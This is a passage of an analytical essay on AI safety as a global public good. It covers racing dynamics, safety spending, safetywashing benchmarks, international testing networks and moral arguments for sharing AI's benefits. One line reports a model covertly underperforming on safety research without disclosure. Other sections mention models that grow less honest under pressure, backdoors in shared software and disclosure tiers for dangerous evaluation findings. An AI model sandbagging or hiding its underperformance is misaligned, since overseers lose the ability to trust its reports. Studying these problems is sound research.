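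Sandler lists the ozone layer among the successes of global public goods and climate change among the failures, although both depend on the sum of what countries do. A major difference is that companies soon had affordable substitutes for CFCs, which only a few firms made. Frontier AI also has few producers, and countries could use the supply chain for advanced chips to penalise those that stay outside an agreement. But frontier AI has no substitute, so a government that gave up the most capable systems would lose far more than governments did by giving up CFCs.

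### Racing to be first

Free-riding leads countries to leave safety work undone. Competition can also lead them to drop precautions. A government may spend less on safety because it fears a rival will put the same money into weapons or more powerful AI, and the rival may have the same fear.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turn this fear into a simple model:

1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ.
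2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team gets 1 point if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

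Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI is safe with probability *s* and the team then avoids the loss *e*. The gain from cutting safety is therefore ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

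*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own skill, and for teams that know everybody's. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
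| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. So does a higher μ, which means that skill matters more and a team gains less by skipping precautions. Having fewer teams usually helps too, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

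The most surprising result is that teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Knowing this gives them a reason to gamble if they are behind, or to hurry if a rival is close behind them. This complicates the Venice signatories' proposal that governments register advanced models, since a public register could give developers this information. But the model leaves out a major benefit of openness, because its teams cannot check one another's precautions and so cannot agree that all of them will be careful. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

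The model also supports the case for one country keeping its lead, because a leader that is far ahead can be more careful. When all teams know each other's skill, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity (*e*). If *e* is 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 20%, while a lead of 0.8 means 80%. However, halving enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead, and trying to hold a rival back could easily increase enmity.

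The percentages mean little because nobody can measure μ or *e* for a real company. The model also makes the race look more dangerous than it may be, because it assumes that there is only one prize, that all precautions slow a team down, and that nobody can change course after seeing a near miss. In practice, several companies can share a market, and some safety work makes a product better. But the model could also understate the danger, because it leaves out teams that hate their rivals so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

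Racing calls for different policies from free-riding. If companies lack a good method for controlling their systems, governments can pay researchers to find one. If companies have the method but skip it to save three months, more research won't help, and they need a rule that applies to all of them. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, all of which make losing the race less painful.

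### How much does the world spend?

McAleese estimated that a little over $100 million was spent on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI that year at $252 billion, which means about four cents went to safety for every $100 of investment. McAleese separately counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical research and the rest on subjects such as policy and governance.

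These figures show that the field is small, but they are rough. McAleese listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated how many people each employed on it, which is especially hard for teams inside large AI companies. The Stanford figure includes mergers and purchases of shares in existing companies, so some of that money did not fund any new AI. It also leaves out much of what the largest technology companies spend on their own data centres.

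The answer also depends on what counts as safety. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons could be safety work or ordinary product development. A narrow definition leaves out much of what companies do to control how their models behave, while a broad one makes it easier for developers to label work as safety when it mainly makes their systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this "safety-washing".

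By Samuelson's condition, the world spends too little on safety if another dollar of safety work would produce more than a dollar of benefit, added up across everyone it protects. A low ratio doesn't prove this by itself. Smoke alarms cost a tiny fraction of what houses do, and that doesn't mean people spend too little on them. The low ratio does make it more likely that good projects remain unfunded, because researchers have had so little money to try them.

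### Do liability, customers and reputation solve the problem?

There is a good argument that markets address much of this problem. A bank won't buy an AI agent that might delete its records, and a hospital won't keep using one that invents test results. A company that makes its models more reliable can charge more for them, so it gets much of the benefit itself. If its product injures someone, it may have to pay damages. A reputation for dangerous products will also make it harder to attract customers, staff and investors.

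Some safety work therefore pays for itself. Sandler uses the term "joint products" for activities that benefit both the contributor and everyone else, and argues that the private benefits make countries more willing to contribute. The same should be true of companies. A monitoring system that stops an agent from wasting a customer's money may also catch an agent trying to break into another company's systems. Companies have also taken precautions without waiting for proof that their models had caused a disaster. In 2025, for example, several added safeguards against biological weapons.

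These incentives work best when the harm is visible, falls on customers and is small enough for the company to pay for. If each life is valued at $10 million, an AI-assisted attack that killed 100,000 people would cause $1 trillion of damage, which would bankrupt almost any company. Its owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no additional reason to prevent an attack ten times as deadly. After an extinction there would be no courts. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to gradual disempowerment, because no particular company would be responsible for people's loss of influence.

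Customers mainly protect themselves. Hugging Face was harmed by a test it had no part in, and a company that wants a cheap coding assistant has little reason to ask how the developer runs its internal tests. Leigh argues that markets reward whoever builds the more capable model much more reliably than whoever delays a dangerous one. Safeguards also tend to help rivals and future generations, who don't pay for them.

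Reputation is more promising in one respect, because an accident at one company can hurt the whole industry. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led to safety improvements across the United States and later contributed to international standards. Blomquist and colleagues describe a similar path in aviation and food safety, where national rules came before global ones. The leading AI companies are few enough to watch one another, and each has an interest in preventing the others' accidents. But this incentive is often strongest after an accident, and it is weak for a company that expects the first company with a powerful system to win the entire market.

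Governments can strengthen these incentives without paying for safety themselves. They could require developers to carry insurance against harm to outsiders, so that riskier companies would pay higher premiums. Insurers could price the risk of smaller accidents, but they would struggle to price a catastrophe that has never happened. Public money would then do the most good where neither customers nor insurers have much reason to pay, such as research on how to keep control of systems more capable than any now in use.

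## Can AI safety research be shared with the whole world?

Public money for safety research helps the whole world only if people everywhere can use the results. Some safety research is useless without expensive computers, some would help criminals, and some would help a rival country build more powerful AI. Supporters of global public goods often assume that everyone can use the results, because copying a research paper costs almost nothing.

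### Which parts are public goods?

Blomquist and colleagues divide the possible public goods in AI safety into three layers. The technical layer consists of tools, such as open-source tests and safety protocols. The knowledge layer is what researchers understand about AI systems and their risks. The institutional layer consists of arrangements for governing AI, such as a procedure for responding to incidents.

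Even when safety research and procedures are free to copy, using them takes money and staff. A few organisations and regions have most of the expertise needed to apply research findings, and a country that adopts another country's incident procedure still has to hire people to carry it out.

Publishing research therefore helps poorer countries less than it might seem. A university with little money can read a paper on monitoring AI agents the day it comes out, but if it can't afford the chips to repeat the experiment, it has to trust the results.

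Blomquist and colleagues also list seven ways to describe what the world should provide. Four are technical safety, scientific understanding, the ability to govern AI, and the infrastructure to develop it. Participants in a December 2024 workshop suggested the other three: human agency, a common stock of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity's interests. The choice of description would lead to very different spending. A fund for safety knowledge would pay for research and make it public, while a fund for AI systems that serve humanity's interests might build them itself.

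Patents and trade secrets can restrict safety knowledge for a while, but it tends to spread because AI researchers have traditionally posted their papers and code online.

Safety tests can be copied for free, but they become less useful as more people see them. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the data that companies use to train new models, and a model may then pass because it was trained on the answers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* therefore recommends keeping part of each test secret, and notes that evaluators may have to withhold a large part to make much difference.

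### Safety work that also makes AI more capable

A more serious difficulty is that some safety research also makes AI systems more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce highly rated ones. This can make the model less likely to give harmful answers, but it also makes the model better at the tasks it is given.

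Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think some kinds of safety work are clearly separable from advances in capability:

- monitoring tools that detect harmful content or discrimination
- protocols for testing safety
- procedures for responding to incidents, and standards for documentation
- tools for auditing AI systems and explaining their behaviour
- basic safeguards such as shutdown mechanisms and access controls

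Other kinds are closely tied to capability:

- alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend
- tests that require sophisticated reasoning by an AI system
- improvements in reliability that also improve performance
- "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't fully check themselves

The boundary between the lists is blurry. Blomquist and colleagues name interpretability tools, which help researchers understand what happens inside a model, as work that people can credibly separate from capability. But they also warn that better interpretability might enable riskier uses of AI. Each claim could be true of different tools, so a funder would have to judge individual projects rather than whole fields.

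The two lists can also help governments decide what needs public money. Better reliability raises the price a company can charge for a product much more than an incident procedure does, so companies are more likely to neglect the procedure, and sharing it is unlikely to help a rival. Governments can often find projects that are both neglected and safe to publish.

Most research on controlling AI systems more capable than today's could cause harm if shared. A global fund that paid only for harmless work would therefore leave out much of the alignment and oversight research that people worried about loss of control most want.

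Governments could instead require companies to share what they discover. Blomquist and colleagues warn that this might discourage private investment, since a company would pay for an advance and then have to give it to competitors. Public funding avoids that problem but doesn't make the results safer to publish.

### Telling safety from capability

To share safety research without spreading capability, funders need some way to tell the two apart. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether popular safety benchmarks could do this. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. The main analysis had three steps:

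1. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, then calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

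| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
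| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids common American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four safety benchmarks in the table measured little that capability tests don't already measure. A company could therefore safetywash by training a larger model and advertising its higher scores on these benchmarks.

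The negative figures are more worrying. More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. This kind of behaviour won't improve just because companies build better models, so it is a good subject for separate safety research.

The study compares models, not research techniques, which limits its use in deciding what to share. A high correlation with capability means that a more capable model will probably score better, but not that every technique for raising the score would help a rival build a more capable model. For example, the Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence is justified, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, but it can still be useful for comparing two techniques on the same model. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good either, since a test that measures nothing useful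 could also be unrelated to capability.

Later research supports the idea that some aspects of safety are separate from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether 27 models would state falsehoods under pressure. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 10% between general ability and avoiding dangerous behaviour.

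But safety benchmarks also disagree with one another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of several on models released in 2024 and 2025. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first of 18 at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising that harmless behaviour was harmless. The first result may be weak evidence about its values, because the score counts how much of a harmful task a model completes. A model that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.

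On another benchmark, a program that labelled every record of an AI agent's behaviour "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models. Whether this benchmark seemed to measure capability also depended on the scoring rule. Models' headline scores had a 76% correlation with their scores on a general knowledge test, but the correlation was only 16% for the share of harmless records they identified correctly.

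*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by testing 13 open models on every pairing of questions and scoring methods from five benchmarks. The scoring method affected the results more than the questions did. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, hate or political campaigning, where context matters more.

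A government that receives another country's safety scores may learn very little from them unless it also knows how the testers scored the answers and how much chance could have affected the result. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. Its true score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a model that got 87 right might be no better.

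### What rivals could agree to share

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials from several national AI safety institutes, though all took part as individuals. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025), published that June, covers three areas of technical research:

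- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm would be.
- **Development** covers deciding what a system should do, building it to do that, and checking that it does.
- **Control** means monitoring a system in use and intervening when something goes wrong.

The document discusses research in these areas that developers would want to share even with competitors. Its first example is an agreed risk threshold, such as a rule that a model is too dangerous if it can substantially help people carry out cyberattacks. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards.

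The aviation comparison is reasonable for accidents, which can hurt the whole industry. It is less reassuring for research with military uses, because knowing how to get the best performance from an AI model might help someone build a weapon, while knowing why a rival's aircraft crashed usually doesn't.

The Singapore document relies partly on Bucknall and colleagues, who consider in more detail what a country risks by working with a rival. Joint research could advance the most powerful AI systems everywhere, or help the rival in particular. It could also reveal national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They apply these concerns to four kinds of work:

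| Work | Why cooperation could be safe | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a company used | It can be limited to checking specific claims | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's chips or security |
| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | They mostly write down what everyone already knows | Countries could push for standards that favour their own companies |
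| Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety research | Everyone using it can see more of what the others are doing | A partner could use the computers to build dangerous systems |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of what models can and will do | Some subjects, such as bias, involve few secrets | Techniques for revealing a model's full abilities could also improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easiest areas of AI safety research to share. For verification, they point to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory using only certified sensors with a set resolution. Each country could check what the treaty allowed without seeing everything else. Similar methods for AI are still at an early stage.

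Their comparison covers the risks of cooperation and leaves its benefits for later research, so the safest work on the list isn't necessarily the most valuable. For example, agreeing on what counts as an incident would be very safe but wouldn't prevent one.

A second meeting, in May 2026, led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its contributors came from 13 countries and included people at Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It includes repairing software flaws faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Much of this work is well suited to sharing because it protects people without making any AI model more capable, although attackers can also use tools that help defenders find software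 flaws.

The 2026 version also changed the test for shared interest. In 2025 the test was whether developers would benefit from sharing something widely, but now it is whether they face "minimal downside risks" in collaborating on it. More research passes the new test, but low risk alone may not give a company much reason to share.

The contributors think that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, publishing more research would not have helped much in those cases, because the developers needed stronger reasons to use the methods they already had.

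### What countries already share

National AI safety institutes do some of their testing together. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to a network that began in 2024, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In December 2025 the network changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

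The network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a third exercise on AI agents. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the UK that tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Countries without leading AI companies can contribute a great deal to this work, because testers have to know the language and culture.

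The third exercise covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also worked with its South Korean counterpart to test whether agents could do routine office work without leaking data. In a separate challenge, participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI applications reveal private information, and found that protection varied by language.

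In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first joint guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. Anyone can download it, so it is close to a pure public good. It addresses some of the problems that make safety scores hard to compare, but it is far from a best-shot breakthrough in controlling powerful AI.

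Members still pursue their own interests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said the US institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This needn't prevent cooperation, since a country may gain from having others adopt its testing methods.

Governments also pay for research directly. Canada's programme has several parts, with the amounts below in Canadian dollars:

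- The Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* describes a $1 million partnership with the UK institute, signed in July 2025, to fund alignment research.
- The Logic reported on funding of up to $700,000 per project over two or three years. Topics include how developers, users and regulators can share information about flaws in AI systems so that someone can fix them.
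- The government is spending $50 million to expand its institute, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute funds foreign researchers as well as Canadians, which is more generous than the simplest model of free-riding predicts for a small country. Canada may be paying partly for benefits it can keep, such as expertise and influence over standards. The grants are still small for the task, since $700,000 could support a few researchers, while the systems they study can cost billions of dollars to build.

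Non-profit laboratories have less reason than companies to keep results secret, because they have no product to protect. The Center for AI Safety released the code for the safetywashing study, which several of its researchers worked on. But non-profits often depend on companies for access, as METR did when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

More money may also buy less than funders expect if researchers delegate the work to AI. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

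### Between full publication and secrecy

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make an AI model explain how to produce a dangerous virus. Publishing the method would help terrorists, but keeping it secret would leave other developers unaware that their models might have the same flaw. The researcher could instead tell the affected companies and a few government institutes, and publish only a general description.

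The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends this kind of selective disclosure. It advises evaluators to publish as much as possible by default, including the purpose of a test, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest, but to withhold details that would help people misuse a model. Evaluators could still share some of these details with trusted governments, and give the developer whatever it needs to fix the problems they find.

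The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* applies a similar approach to tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The forum represents leading AI companies, and its proposal has three levels:

| Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted experts, governments and other developers | Detailed methods and results, and specific accounts of how an attack might happen |
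| The developer and others who need to act | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

Researchers can share a method more widely once the developer has fixed the weakness it exploits, or after a set period such as 12 months. This makes sense for a model that a company runs on its own computers, but it could be a mistake for an open-weight model, because the method may work indefinitely on copies people have already downloaded.

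The forum's version is also more cautious than the Canadian one. It would publish information only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe, and would sometimes conceal which model had performed badly. There are good security reasons for this, but a company could also use them to hide an embarrassing result. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model *can't* do something dangerous, since outsiders need to check the claim and publishing the evidence should reveal less that is dangerous. Letting an independent evaluator, rather than the company, decide what to withhold would be safer still.

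Blomquist and colleagues suggest using trusted intermediaries, and a national institute could play this role. The intermediary would need to prevent outsiders from copying a company's model, and prevent the company from seeing the evaluator's test questions and training the model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements don't protect both parties adequately, and that evaluators' secrets are especially exposed. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep the test data private, so the problem may be partly technical.

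Trust between governments is hard to build. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the international network of AI safety institutes, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Even if they share generously, information that stays within the network is a club good, which only members can use. China, one of the two leading AI powers, isn't a member, so its developers might never hear about a flaw that also affects their models.

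A country can sometimes benefit from sharing safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Some AI safeguards, such as a shutdown procedure, may be equally easy to separate from the systems they protect. A method for aligning a very powerful AI might be harder to separate, and a government that discovered one would have to weigh the risk of its rival's AI being uncontrolled against the risk of that AI becoming more capable.

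## Why should everyone benefit from AI?

A country can share safety research out of self-interest, because an accident in a rival's laboratory could kill its own citizens. Sharing the medicines, services and income that AI produces needs a broader justification. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a detailed moral case for it in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. Both work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to share these benefits, but the views in the paper are their own.

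### Forceps and seat belts

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps for difficult births. The alternatives included caesarean sections, which often killed the mother. To protect their business, the family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, hiding it in bags and under sheets. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated a similar device, invented independently, and within a decade forceps were standard practice.

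Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. The company patented the design but let other carmakers use it for free. The belt halved the rate of injury in accidents and has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

These cases show how many lives can depend on whether an inventor shares an invention, but sharing was easier for Volvo than it would have been for the Chamberlens. Volvo could give away its seat belt design and still sell cars, whereas the forceps were what set the Chamberlens apart from other surgeons. A company that gave away its best AI model would be closer to the Chamberlens' position.

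### The central claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's central claim is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They count a technology as advanced if it could transform many parts of life and do an enormous amount of good, as electricity did. If AI turns out to matter less than that, the claim may not apply to it.

Benefiting materially from AI means more than having an opportunity to benefit. About two billion people have no internet access. If a company offered a free AI tutor to the whole world, they would have an opportunity of a sort, but they couldn't use it. They would benefit if a local school ran the tutor for them, or if they received some of the money made from AI.

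The claim that everyone should benefit from AI rules out letting the technology's owners keep all the gains. It doesn't require equal shares, and inventors can still earn more than anyone else. Other considerations can also outweigh it, so a company needn't release a dangerous model to everyone if it can spread the benefits more safely.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments, which differ in whom they help most and who has to act:

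| Argument | Who has the clearest claim | When the claim ends | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights and essential goods | People whose basic needs are unmet | When those needs are met | States first, then others who can help |
| Global benefit and squandered potential | Anyone whose life AI could improve | When sharing would do little good or cost too much | Anyone who can share, especially developers |
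| Circumstances of birth | People whose birthplace limits their chances | When life chances are equal | States, or all fortunate people and organisations |
| Tree of knowledge | Anyone who contributes, even indirectly | No fixed point | Those who build on shared knowledge |
| Global economic institutions | People whom the world economy treats unjustly | When the world economy is just | Everyone who takes part in it, above all the powerful |

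### Needs, potential and luck

Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed this right to science because they thought countries needed it to develop. The right has since had much less attention than political and civil liberties.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their argument on a short list of rights to basic goods such as food, health, shelter and education. If people can't get these goods without a certain technology, they have a claim to the technology. During an epidemic, for example, their claim to the only effective drug would override its owner's right to withhold it.

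Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that hardly anyone needs most current uses of AI in this way, but they think it is enough for a technology to be the best feasible way of meeting a need. They also expect the standard for a decent life to rise as technology improves. If AI made good medical advice available almost everywhere, people in a village without it could reasonably demand it. The strength of this argument for a right to AI therefore depends partly on how useful AI becomes.

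A company might also object that human rights are the responsibility of governments. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when governments fail, the duty passes to others who can help, including whoever controls the technology. The company would still have some choice in how to help.

The argument from global benefit applies even when nobody is in need. Its premise is that if you can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, you ought to do it. A developer that shares powerful AI widely could improve billions of lives, so reserving it for a few rich customers would waste a huge amount of human potential. Some philosophers go further and say we must always do whatever produces the most good. Others find this far too demanding, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

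However, advanced AI is very expensive to build, so it is unclear whether developers can share it at little cost. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should judge the cost relative to the benefit. This concedes too much, because if a large enough benefit makes any cost minor, their modest premise becomes almost as demanding as the theory they wanted to avoid. It would be better to distinguish the cost of building a model from the cost of sharing it. Once a company has spent $1 billion on a model, serving another user adds only the cost of a little computing time. But the company won't build the next model unless it expects to recover the $1 billion.

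The argument from circumstances of birth starts with inequality. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country. Many people think it is unfair for anyone to be worse off through no fault of their own. Access to technologies such as electricity has done much to make some countries richer than others, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want fortunate people to use AI, the next such technology, to narrow the gap. The argument doesn't depend on who caused global inequality, so it is harder to refute with historical evidence.

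Critics can agree that the situation is unfair and still deny that they have a duty to fix it. Some think we owe strangers help only if we have wronged them or share certain institutions with them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that ordinary morality gives us weighty reasons to prefer fairer outcomes. That won't convince people who don't share this intuition, but their argument about economic institutions is partly meant for them.

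### Shared knowledge and shared institutions

AI developers rely on centuries of mathematics, on public universities and power grids, and on text that millions of people wrote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance the "global tree of knowledge". They argue that science is a shared practice, so people who profit from it should give something back. They also think everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something from it, including the miner who digs up minerals for chips and the teacher who taught an engineer to read.

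One objection is that people don't have to pay for benefits they receive passively. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively collect knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* describes a similar argument that compares an inventor to a worker who lays the last brick in a dam and then claims to own the dam. Critics reply that people have already paid for shared knowledge by paying for education. The philosopher Adam Moore adds that if relying on other people's knowledge cancelled an inventor's rights, it would also cancel a student's right to a good grade. Moore's objection has little force against Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who let inventors keep a larger share. The point about payment is more serious, since companies already pay wages and taxes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments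 are fair to everyone who contributed, which is plausible for a badly paid miner but less so for a well-paid professor.

It is also hard to see what a fisher on a remote island contributed to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace every contribution, so the most practical solution is to include everyone. This doesn't show that the fisher has earned a share, though it may be a sensible way to run a fund. They mention Thomas Paine's view that the uncultivated earth belongs to everyone as another possible basis for the fisher's claim. On that view, AI companies would owe the fisher something for the natural resources they use, but many people reject it.

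In the argument from global economic institutions, the world economy is something like a government. Trade ties people together, treaties and sanctions enforce the rules, and those rules shape people's lives whether or not they agree to them. We expect institutions with this much power within a country to be just. The world economy fails badly by that standard, since 650 million people go hungry and 150 million children have stunted growth. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh partly blame specific rules, such as those that let political elites sell a country's natural resources for their own gain. They argue that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares the duty to repair it, and that AI companies both profit from the system and have unusual power to help.

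Some philosophers think that full principles of justice apply only within a state, where people share a constitution and a legal system. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the world economy also fails weaker tests, such as whether everybody has enough. If that is the right test, people's claim to share in AI's benefits ends once they have enough, as does a claim based on human rights. The most direct remedy for unfair trade rules would also be fairer trade rules. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh support such reforms, but want technology to help because governments haven't carried them out.

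These arguments make a better case for helping poor people than for giving everyone a share. A dentist born in a rich country such as Switzerland may have all she needs and do well out of the world economy. The arguments about rights, birth and institutions then give her little claim to a share, although Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the one about birth as applying to everyone. The argument from global benefit gives her a weak claim, because an extra $1,000 would help a poor person far more than it would help her. Her best claim is that she helped to sustain the tree of knowledge, perhaps by paying taxes that funded research.

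### Do inventors own what they make?

Many people believe that if you create something through your own work, without taking anything from anyone, it is yours. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and sells it only on terms the researcher chooses. Patients who can't afford the drug are no worse off than if nobody had invented it, so the researcher has done them no wrong. By the same reasoning, the Chamberlens wronged nobody by hiding their forceps, and an AI company wrongs nobody by keeping its best model to itself.

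Nozick does limit ownership. Someone who takes the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes, because other people could have used the water if he hadn't taken it. Losing a job to AI wouldn't count as this kind of harm, since Nozick excludes losses from ordinary competition. But if AI-run businesses bought up nearly all the land or energy, as in the worst versions of gradual disempowerment, even Nozick's theory might require them to compensate everyone else.

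Nozick also suggests that a patent should last about as long as it would have taken someone else to make the discovery. If a rival would have matched an AI breakthrough within a year, the inventor could exclude others for only about a year. But this limit wouldn't force a company to reveal its secrets, and secrecy can protect an AI model without a patent.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that owning yourself doesn't automatically give you exclusive control over what you invent. Exclusive control restricts what everyone else may do, and it is unclear how one person's work could impose that restriction on the whole world, especially when many others helped. They note that Article 27 also protects creators' interests, and they agree that inventors deserve a fair return. An inventor could therefore accept their view and still get rich, but a strict follower of Nozick would reject any requirement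 to share, however small.

### Would sharing weaken the reward for innovation?

People who care only about consequences can also defend strong rights for inventors. Research is expensive, and if competitors can copy the results for free, investors may put their money elsewhere. Some technology might then never be built, so nobody would benefit from it. For AI, this could slow progress on medicines that would have saved both poor and rich people.

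Economists disagree about how much protection innovation needs. In 1958 Fritz Machlup wrote that no economist could say with certainty whether patents did more good than harm, though he didn't want to abolish them. Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that being first to market, along with secrecy and extra services, gives inventors enough reward. Governments could also fund research directly or pay prizes for useful inventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the effect of patents seems to vary between industries, so evidence from medicine may have little relevance to AI.

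The history of the forceps is a better argument against secrecy than against rewarding inventors. A modern patent would have required the Chamberlens to publish their design in exchange for a temporary monopoly. Mothers elsewhere might then have benefited decades earlier, and the family could still have made money.

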